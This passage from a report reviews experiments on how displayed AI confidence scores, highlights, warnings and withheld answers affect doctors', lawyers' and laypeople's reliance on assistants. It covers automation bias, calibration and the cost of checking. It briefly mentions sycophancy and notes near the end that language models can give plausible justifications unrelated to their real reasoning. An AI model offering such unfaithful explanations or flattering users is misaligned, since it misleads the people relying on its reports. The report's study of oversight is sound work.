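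Cohen's team also tried a rule that used the probabilities without relying on people to interpret them. After the puzzle experiment, they applied it to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule replaced a person's answer with the AI's when the AI's top probability was far enough above its second, which raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The team did not test the rule on a separate group, so the gain may be inflated, but it suggests that people left much of the information in the probabilities unused.

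### What wrong advice does

The best-known figures on automation bias come from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results.

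When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them had the image in front of them and could have rejected the suggestion. But as Sánchez points out, the researchers had invented the suggestions, the 30% error rate was far above that of real systems, and no patient was at risk. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

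A missing warning can also mislead users. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without prompts, but only 39% when they had them. Highlighting suspicious phrases in an answer could similarly lead users to overlook errors in the unmarked phrases. The best detector from Obeso's team missed 28% of invented details, and a lawyer may check those less carefully than she would without highlights.

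*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with written advice, which is closer to what an assistant produces. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

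Zwaan and colleagues replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The design supports their objection because the comparison group had error-free advice and nobody worked without AI. The 14 points therefore combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The source of the advice may not matter much either. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

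If the physicians went wrong because nothing distinguished the three bad recommendations from the good ones, a confidence score that distinguished them could have helped. If they neglected evidence in the case because a machine had already given an answer, a high score on a wrong answer would probably make the problem worse. The trial displayed no scores, and its results can't show which explanation is right.

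### Experts who ignore good advice

Other doctors have the opposite problem. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's advice.

Dermatologists were wrong at first in 1,384 cases where the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). They were right at first in another 569 cases where the AI was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). They therefore missed far more right answers by not taking good advice (1,245) than they lost by following bad advice (82). Overall, the advice added 57 right answers out of 5,352, which matches the improvement of about one percentage point that Küper and colleagues report.

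Sánchez describes a similar result with a language model. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a much older model than today's, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, so the reason is unclear.

A confidence score could help doctors like these if it showed them which advice to double-check. To do that, it has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the doctor and the AI disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 experienced trivia players. On each bonus question, a team gave its own answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before choosing a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered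 carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, which was right.

When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's reported confidence did little better than chance. This is a serious problem for any displayed score. An AUROC over all questions can hide it because it includes the easy questions on which everybody agrees, and it can also hide poor ranking within a topic. The scores in the tournament came from systems that other participants had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a good probe might do better. A hospital can test this by asking doctors to write down answers to a sample of questions before they see the assistant's, then calculating the AUROC only on questions where the doctor and the assistant disagree.

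People are also less likely to correct a mistake when an AI agrees with it. When one of the two AIs supported a team's wrong answer, the team passed up a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time. Skilled teams did this especially often. Players and AIs did better together than either did alone, and the teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

### Clinicians who see an AI's uncertainty

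Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed breast ultrasound images to 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians first worked alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with its probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumor and a malignant one. The researchers called a top probability below 90% "low confidence". On low-confidence images, trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than on images with only a diagnosis, and agreement was 0.19 lower. Clinicians also took about 50% longer per image.

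The clinicians seem to have checked more when the AI was unsure, which is the intended effect of a score. But low-confidence images are also harder, so clinicians might have hesitated over them even without a score. Zhang's team compared cases at the same confidence level with and without the score displayed, so their experiment is better evidence that the score itself changes behavior, even though its participants were not professionals.

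Rezaeian and colleagues' results give little support to their other conclusion, that high scores substantially increased trust and reduced accuracy. Trust rose by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675), and they describe only the first fall as significant. The estimates for trust and agreement were about equally precise for the two groups, so the larger fall in accuracy should have the smaller p-value. The two p-values have probably been swapped. If so, the significant fall in accuracy was on the low-confidence images, most likely because they were harder.

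Showing uncertainty can also make doctors faster. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on MRI scans. For half the cases, a colored map showed where the model was unsure. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

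The two sets of cases were balanced, so the physicians placed more trust in work of roughly the same quality and spent less time on it. That is an improvement only if they caught as many errors as before, which Duan and colleagues did not measure. The map marked the faulty region in four of five obvious failures, but the study does not report whether the physicians corrected those regions.

The results on time are consistent with people using a display of uncertainty to decide what to check. They would slow down where the display marks an answer as uncertain and speed up elsewhere. If so, the harm depends on how many errors are in the parts the display doesn't mark. A developer who tests a display should therefore count the errors that users miss in high-scoring answers as well as those they catch in low-scoring ones.

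Rezaeian's team cites an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less likely to follow a system's recommendations blindly.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A doctor deciding when to overrule an AI assistant has to weigh its confidence against her own, and the display may change how she judges both. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 laypeople doing the same income task that Zhang's team had used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI whose average confidence was 80%, and then 40 alone again, stating how sure they were each time.

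Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterwards. Their accuracy did not change. The AI was right 80% of the time, so its confidence was justified, but the participants were right only 64% of the time. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident, but that correlation disappeared once they began working with the AI.

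Telling participants after every prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect. With this feedback, their confidence in the last stage no longer differed significantly from their confidence in the first. Doctors often wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never find out, so feedback would protect them less.

The experiment had no group that saw the AI's predictions without its confidence, so the predictions alone may account for part of the change. Li and colleagues argue that the AI did not simply make everybody more confident, because some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But people with extreme ratings also drift back toward the average when they repeat a task. It is concerning that the change persisted after the AI was gone, but nobody has yet confirmed this persistence in professionals.

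If this does happen to doctors, a loss of skill could make it worse. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. A hospital that introduces a score could guard against both effects by occasionally asking doctors to answer without the assistant and say how sure they are.

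### Whether people notice an inaccurate score

Users may not notice whether a score has been calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested several versions of a score in two experiments with laypeople. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the AI's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could change their rating.

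Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Participants trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated scores about equally, and their decisions followed both about equally closely. Calibration may still matter, because the raw scores were only 6 to 9 points off on average, which is hard to notice in 20 examples. An error as large as the ECE of 0.61 for token probability in the Spanish test would be much easier to spot. But a hospital cannot count on its users to report that the percentages have become inaccurate, so it still needs random checks.

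People also don't take percentages at face value. Prospect theory, from behavioral economics, describes how they weigh a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79% and on a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. For people to treat a true 80% as 80%, the screen would have to show about 91%. When Nizri's team adjusted the displayed scores in this way, people's decisions followed the calibrated scores more closely.

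According to Nizri's team, an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstating an AI's confidence could improve people's final accuracy. This makes sense if people ignore good advice as often as Küper's dermatologists did. But an exaggerated score also pushes people toward the AI's wrong answers, so it helps only where the AI is the better judge. A doctor who sees "91%" beside an answer with an 80% chance of being right is also misinformed, and she will underestimate how often she needs to check. A hospital that wants doctors to use good advice more often could show them the assistant's accuracy on its own past cases. Nizri's team cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in single predictions.

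### Professionals compared with laypeople

None of these experiments tested professionals and laypeople on the same task with the same display, so comparing the two groups means comparing studies with different tasks and stakes.

Experience seems to make people less likely to follow an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners did, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. Küper's dermatologists ignored most of the AI's good advice, and the more experienced ones relied on it even less. In the spinal MRI study, the uncertainty map raised residents' trust by 0.9 points and senior physicians' by 0.4, but the study had only three doctors at each level, so the gap could reflect differences between individuals. A score may therefore influence junior staff most, and they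 are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Training alone does not appear to stop wrong AI advice from misleading people. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. All of them had taken the course, though, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Laypeople have little knowledge of their own to check a score against. Palod's participants did little better than guessing when they saw only an answer. Following an accurate score is sensible for them, and probably better than relying on a fluent explanation, but they can't tell when the score is wrong. A patient therefore needs a more accurate score than a doctor, who needs it to be reliable in cases where she would have answered differently.

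The lay experiments also involved small payments and no real harm. Zhang's workers gained five cents for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. A patient frightened by a diagnosis may read a percentage much less calmly.

Doctors in practice may be more easily swayed by an AI's answer than the doctors in some of these experiments. The teams led by Zhang, Küper, Li and Gor all asked participants to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. A doctor who asks an assistant for a dose usually hasn't worked it out herself, so she has no answer of her own to compare and may accept the assistant's more readily.

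### Displays based on activations

The scores discussed so far came from a model's output probabilities, its stated confidence or repeated runs. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) showed readings from a language model's activations to 246 people. The readings described the model's personality traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and did not estimate whether its answers were correct.

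Participants chatted with Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes and then rated how strongly it had shown each of six traits. One group saw no readings, another saw a chart of readings computed once at the start, and a third saw a chart updated after every message. The two groups with charts gave ratings closer to the readings, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updated chart brought ratings closer than the fixed one did. People without a chart became more confident over the course of the study that they could predict the model, although they were no more accurate. People with a chart did not become more confident.

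The experiment by Karny and colleagues shows that ordinary users can understand and use a display based on activations. But the researchers graded participants against the same readings that the charts displayed, so the experiment partly measures how well people remembered the chart. One participant, whose chatbot had given friendly advice on making friends, rated it as fully empathetic. The researchers counted this as a large error because the readings had been negative throughout, although the replies read as supportive. A correctness score avoids this problem, because a pharmacist can check whether a dose is right without looking at the activations.

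No published trial appears to have shown doctors, lawyers or bankers a probe's estimate that an answer was correct. Evidence from other scores suggests that professionals would probably accept more answers with high scores and spend longer on those with low ones. It gives little reason to expect fewer errors unless the low scores lead to a check that adds new information. Some of this evidence also comes from scores that may be better calibrated than a probe's. Zhang's scores matched outcomes very well, while the medical probes that Mishra's team tested still had an ECE of 0.14 after correction.

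A trial could settle much of this using written cases, which would put no patient at risk. Doctors would see the same answers with or without scores, and researchers would record which sources they opened and their final decisions. The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that doctors accept. Suppose this share is 40% without scores and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 30%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the standard formula requires about 356 wrong answers in each group. If each doctor reads 20 answers and 2 are wrong, each group needs 178 doctors, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

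Making 6 of the 20 answers wrong would reduce the number of doctors needed to about 60 per group. But it would also make them more suspicious than they would be of a real assistant, so the result might not apply on the ward. The trial should also test misleading scores, by showing a third group scores that are too high on some of the wrong answers. A probe may produce such scores when the questions change.

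## Choosing between a number, a highlight, a warning and no answer

A developer with a tested score can show it as a percentage, highlight doubtful phrases, turn it into a warning or withhold low-scoring answers. This choice can affect how much people check, even when the score is the same.

### A percentage, a diagram or shaded words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays. They gave 192 people with no medical occupation eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web. Each group of 48 saw a different screen:

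- **No score:** only the answer.
- **Whole answer:** one percentage with a red bar.
- **Steps:** a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading, darker where the model had been less sure of a word.

The percentages for whole answers and steps came from the model's stated confidence, and the shading came from token probabilities, so none of the scores came from a probe.

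| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could all be due to chance. Shaded words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the two changes canceled out. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the same shift would raise final accuracy from 79% to 84%, because there would be more right answers to accept.

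The shading may have reassured people, because most words in a fluent wrong answer are easy to predict and so stay unshaded. Highlights from a probe trained to find invented names and dates, like the one Obeso's team built, might work better, but this experiment can't show that.

The step-by-step diagram instead lowered the chance that a participant clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the chance of a web search from 34.2% to 24.7%, while agreement stayed about the same. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checks. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarized "all key information".

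The drop in searching is less worrying than it sounds, because it came mostly on answers that needed no correction. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. The paper's figures for link clicks are harder to interpret, because its text gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

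The single percentage had the mildest effects. People became slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 without a score). They also reported using a web search more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). A score should encourage this kind of checking, but it did not lead to better decisions. The questions were hard for laypeople even with a search engine. One participant who described verifying everything carefully got only half of them right.

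The three displays differed in layout, level of detail and the source of the score, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The scores were also uncalibrated, and some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not match the quality of its answers. A doctor who can judge what she finds in a drug reference may benefit more from the same display. But developers have no reason, based on this result, to expect any of the three to improve patients' decisions.

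### Words and warnings

A developer can replace the percentage with a phrase such as "likely correct". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research showing that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. "Possible" is the exception, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. A warning about a "possible error" could therefore alarm one doctor and leave another unconcerned. Using a small, fixed set of phrases, with the range of percentages printed beside each, would avoid much of this confusion.

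Warnings may also work better in the first person. Villavicencio's team cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made users rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Software could add the first-person phrase to the start of any answer with a low probe score. It should not rely on the model's own hedging, because Ji's team found that a model's hesitant wording can have almost no relation to its uncertainty.

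A one-line warning may also have little effect above four paragraphs of fluent argument. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research showing that longer explanations make users more confident in an answer regardless of its accuracy. The software could therefore shorten low-scoring answers as well as mark them.

The main advantage of a warning over a percentage is that it can include the next step, such as "Check this dose in the drug reference" for a nurse or "Call your pharmacist before taking this" for a patient. Neither person has to decide whether 62% is high or low. But the developer has to choose the score at which the warning appears, and a well-chosen score can become unsuitable as the assistant improves.

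In the earlier example, where an assistant invents 20 of every 100 details, the best detector built by Obeso's team raises 22 warnings, and about 14 are right. If a better assistant invents only 2 of every 100, the same detector raises about 11 warnings, and only one or two are right. A lawyer who has checked seven flagged citations and found them all genuine may ignore the eighth warning. The developer should therefore track the share of warnings that are right and raise the threshold for showing one if that share falls too low.

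### Asking for a decision first

The software can also prompt the doctor to enter her own dose before it shows the assistant's answer or the score. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

Asking users to answer before they see the AI's answer may make them more likely to reject it when it is right. The dermatologists in Küper's study all gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they accepted only 10% of its corrections. The study had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, so answering first may not be the reason, but people could well defend an answer they have already written down.

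This design suits professionals who have their own opinion but may give it up too easily. It is less useful to a doctor who asks because she doesn't know the dose, and it makes little sense for most patients. A hospital could use it for a few high-risk drugs or for a random sample of questions. The random sample would also provide cases where the doctor and the assistant disagree, and the hospital should test the score on those cases.

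A milder version shows the answer immediately and reveals the score only after the doctor has said what she would do. She would judge the answer on its merits before a high percentage could influence her. None of the experiments described here tested that order.

### Telling readers what to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, began by finding out what readers want to know about a doubtful passage. Twelve people who used language models every day read three long texts by a small model and marked whatever they doubted. They wanted to know:

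- exactly which part was doubtful, which might be a date, a whole sentence or the connection between two claims
- why it was doubtful
- what source or background knowledge would help them judge it
- which passages to check first

These readers did not want to check everything. They usually planned to search the web to check names and dates, and preferred to ask the model again about vague or unexplained statements. Some were content to leave a doubtful point unchecked if it was hard to verify and didn't affect their understanding. A percentage gives these readers a rough idea of how doubtful something is, but little of the other information they want.

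The researchers then built a tool that lists doubtful passages from most to least suspect. Clicking on a passage shows what might be wrong with it and suggests a way to check it. Eighteen people used the tool on one text and, on another, a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks on each text before handing it to an imaginary teammate.

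With the simpler labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With the ranked list, they spent only 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments about the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time, up from 62.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Both displays used the same model to score sentences, so much of the gain must have come from how the tool broke up, ordered and explained the doubtful passages. A developer may get more from redesigning the screen than from raising the AUROC by a few hundredths. But the texts came from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had left out texts that were nearly free of errors. With a better assistant, even the passages rated most doubtful would often be correct, and people would make more unnecessary checks.

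The ranked list also discouraged people from reading the rest of the text. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another found that her understanding of the text became fragmented. The radiology readers who overlooked cancers that the AI failed to mark had a similar problem. Mei and colleagues suggest letting users switch between focused checking and a review of the full text.

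Software could also add one or two randomly chosen passages to each list. If checks keep finding errors in those passages, the ranking is missing too many. Eight of the 18 participants complained of too much or repeated information in the explanations, so the reason for doubt should fit in a sentence, with the rest available on request.

### Withholding the answer

All these displays rely on the user to respond sensibly to doubt. The software can avoid this by hiding any answer with a low score. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025), Huang, Datla and colleagues at the US bank Capital One describe a working system of this kind that they built for customer-support agents who look up the bank's procedures while helping customers.

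When an agent asks a question, the software fetches relevant passages from about 8,500 internal documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The software runs the question, passages and answer through Llama 3.1 8B and records the activations at one layer for every token of the answer. A small neural network called an LSTM reads these activations in order and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the software doesn't show the agent the answer.

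The researchers sampled answers that agents had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and experts labeled each one for correctness, completeness and truthfulness. During training, the researchers penalized the LSTM when its average confidence differed from its accuracy, which raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.772. A method based on token probabilities scored 0.663, and a commercial detector that reads only the text scored 0.634 after further training on the task. The researchers say a simpler network could not do the job, but they give no figures for one. Since Lee's team found that one-line probes matched more complex ones, another developer should try the simple version first.

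Without withholding, 90% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5 the system withheld 29.9% of them, and 95% of the rest were right. For 1,000 answers, the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Threshold | Withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers still shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 49 | 95 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 299 | 65 | 234 | 35 |
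| 0.9 | 520 | 86 | 434 | 14 |

At every threshold, most of the withheld answers were right. The lowest threshold stops about half the errors while withholding fairly few answers. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 withholds another 155 answers and stops 16 more errors, so agents look up about ten more answers by hand for each extra error they avoid. That may be worthwhile for a question about fraud but probably not for one about opening hours.

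Reading the middle layer worked better than reading the last one. The system withheld 31.3% of the answers, and 97% of the rest were right, so users would see about 21 wrong answers for every 1,000 the model generated, instead of 35. Reading the middle layer was also faster, at 127 milliseconds per answer instead of 206. Stacey's team found the same advantage for middle layers.

These results come from a sample of answers that agents chose to rate, so the share of right answers in daily use could be higher or lower. Huang and colleagues also don't report what agents did when no answer appeared. They may have opened the right document, guessed or asked a colleague, and the system's value depends on which of these they did.

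Experiments suggest that withholding an AI's answer can itself mislead doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians worked on three cases alone and on six others with an AI that gave a score for each condition. For half of the clinicians, the software replaced the AI's wrong predictions and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

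These are the results for the conditions on which the software judged the AI's prediction potentially harmful, nearly all of them because the prediction was wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

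Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The overall difference in accuracy between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues think clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. But every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe" the condition was present.

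The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference was significant, and the experienced group also had more physicians and more older clinicians. Practice with the system may reduce missed treatments, but a hospital shouldn't count on that.

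The experiment also tested withholding under better conditions than a hospital would have. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, but a real probe would let some through. So a hospital that withholds answers should look for missed treatments as well as wrong ones. It could also name the condition and ask the clinician for a decision about it. A more direct message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed. Please assess it yourself.", would do this, but it hasn't been tested.

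An assistant for patients should withhold an answer only when it can also refer them to a pharmacist, a nurse line or a reliable page on the subject. Patients who see only a message that the system can't help may ask another chatbot that answers everything.

### Grading the evidence instead of the model

OpenEvidence, a company that runs a medical search engine for clinicians, chose another kind of label. In July, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter to the research behind an answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* explains the letters:

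- **A:** the best achievable studies for the question, such as randomized trials or rigorous reviews, or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- **B:** suitable studies with notable limits, such as small samples.
- **C:** expert opinion and other weak designs, or better studies with serious flaws.
- **D:** case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from how a disease works.
- **U:** the system can't assign a grade.

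The software first decides whether the question is suitable for grading. It then scores each paper it finds for quality, certainty and relevance, and a trained model assesses the evidence as a whole. The method builds on GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence that began with an informal group in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls it the standard for developing guidelines.

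Unlike a probe score, a letter grade for the strength of the evidence doesn't require access to the model's activations, so a company can offer it with any language model. A doctor can open the cited papers to understand the reason for a grade and dispute it, but she can't inspect a weighted sum of several thousand activations. She also needs to know how strong the evidence is even when the assistant has reported it perfectly.

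The grade rates the evidence an answer cites, not whether the answer is correct. If the assistant cites an excellent trial of a blood thinner but copies the dose wrongly, the evidence could still earn an A, and a hurried doctor could take the A as approval of the dose. An accurate answer can also get a D. An AI system assigns the grade, and it can make mistakes. OpenEvidence gives no accuracy figures in its announcement and calls the feature "a starting point" that complements formal reviews.

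An assistant could show the evidence grade and use a probe without displaying its score. If an answer had an A but a low probe score, the assistant would warn the doctor to compare it with the cited trial. It would not need to add a warning to an answer with a D and a high probe score, because the doctor could already see from the grade that the evidence is weak. If the grade and the probe score were both shown as numbers, she might confuse them.

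Lawyers and bankers could use similar labels. An AI legal assistant could mark whether a cited decision binds the court or is only persuasive, and a bank's AI assistant could separate figures in audited accounts from figures in a news report. These labels would also need checking, but a lawyer or banker can do that against the source.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user who sees a score still has to decide whether to check the answer. Suppose it costs a law firm $30 of an associate's time to look up a citation, and an invented citation that reaches the court costs the firm $5,000. If p is the chance that a citation is invented, skipping the check costs 5,000 × p on average. Skipping therefore pays only if:

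5,000 × p < 30, or p < 0.006

Skipping the check saves money on average only if the chance of error is below 0.6%. A citation marked 99% certain has a 1% chance of being invented, so skipping the check costs $50 on average, while checking costs $30. The associate should still check it. This assumes that a check always catches an invented citation. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.75%.

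A citation marked 99.5% certain would pass the test if the percentage were accurate, but its accuracy is very hard to establish. To be reasonably sure that a band's error rate is below 0.6%, the firm would need to check about 500 citations from that band and find no inventions. It would also need more accurate labels than those in Obeso's study. No displayed percentage is likely to justify skipping a check when the stakes are this high.

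When the stakes are lower, the score can save work. If a mistake in an internal summary costs $200 to fix and a check still costs $30, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 30/200, or 15%. Answers marked 90% could then go out unchecked, as long as random samples keep showing that about 90% of them are correct.

The score is more useful to the law firm when there is too little time to check everything. Suppose a brief has forty citations, the deadline leaves time for ten checks, and the probe sorts the citations like this:

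| Group | Citations | Chance that each is invented | Expected inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Middle scores | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Highest scores | 20 | 2.5% | 0.5 |

Ten citations picked at random would contain one invented citation on average, while the ten with the lowest scores would contain 2.5. Missing the extra 1.5 would have cost the firm $7,500, and the ten checks cost $300 either way. Only the order matters here, so the percentages don't have to be accurate. The software could show the associate a numbered list with no percentages.

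The associate should also consider how each citation is used. If a citation in the middle group supports the central argument and would cost $20,000 if it failed, the expected loss is 10% of that, or $2,000. If an ordinary citation in the lowest group would cost $5,000, the expected loss is 25% of that, or $1,250, so she should check the central one first.

The thirty citations she doesn't reach can be expected to include 1.5 invented ones, at an expected cost of $7,500, while checking all thirty would cost only $900. Leaving even one citation in the top group unchecked has an expected cost of $125, about four times the price of a check. The firm should therefore find another associate, ask for more time or remove citations it doesn't need. Seeing "97.5%" beside the twenty in the top group may make her feel safe leaving them unchecked, which is a good reason to give her the list without the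 figures.

### Comparing the options

These options can be combined. A hospital might withhold the lowest-scoring answers, put a warning on the next-lowest group and show no percentages. Whatever it chooses, it should decide in advance what would count as failure and compare the results with those of users who see no score.

| Option | Best suited to | Main benefit | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
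| Percentage for the whole answer | Professionals who can check answers | Shows which answers are more doubtful | Users miss more errors in high-scoring answers |
| Highlighted phrases | Lawyers and others checking names, dates and citations | Points to the doubtful detail | Users accept more wrong answers or miss errors in unmarked text |
| Warning with a next step | Patients, clients and busy staff | Requires no interpretation of a number | Users dismiss it without checking |
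| Own decision before the score | Experts with an opinion of their own | Protects against wrong advice | Users reject more good advice |
| Ranked list of checks | Reviewers with limited time | Finds more errors per check | Random checks find many errors low on the list |
| Withheld answer | Staff with another source to turn to | Keeps many wrong answers off the screen | Users guess, or miss needed treatments |
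| Evidence grade | Clinicians who can read the studies | Shows how strong the research is | Users take an A as proof that the answer is right |

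## What regulators in medicine, finance and law ask for

Before choosing a display, a hospital, bank or law firm has to check whether the law requires a confidence score, whether a score counts as an explanation, and whether showing one can add duties. The main US and EU rules on medical software, credit and legal practice don't require a score for each answer, but several require reasons, which a score doesn't provide.

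### A reason compared with an estimate

An explanation tells the reader why the assistant gave an answer, while a confidence score only estimates whether the answer is right.

Suppose the assistant recommends 2.5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban, twice a day, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. One version of the screen adds "82% confident". Another adds that the drug's US labeling calls for 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. It also lists the patient's figures (84 years, 72 kg and 1.7 mg/dL).

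The doctor knows that the patient was dehydrated when the lab measured 1.7, and that a newer test showed 1.2. Only the age condition still holds, so the dose should be 5 mg. She can find the mistake using the second screen, whereas the first could only make her wonder whether there was one.

If the assistant had misremembered the labeling and given a wrong cutoff for weight, its reason would look just as convincing, but a low score might still prompt the doctor to open the label.

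A written reason also has to be the real one. A language model can give a plausible justification that had no influence on its answer, and a high confidence score beside the answer doesn't show that the justification is genuine.

### The FDA's four criteria

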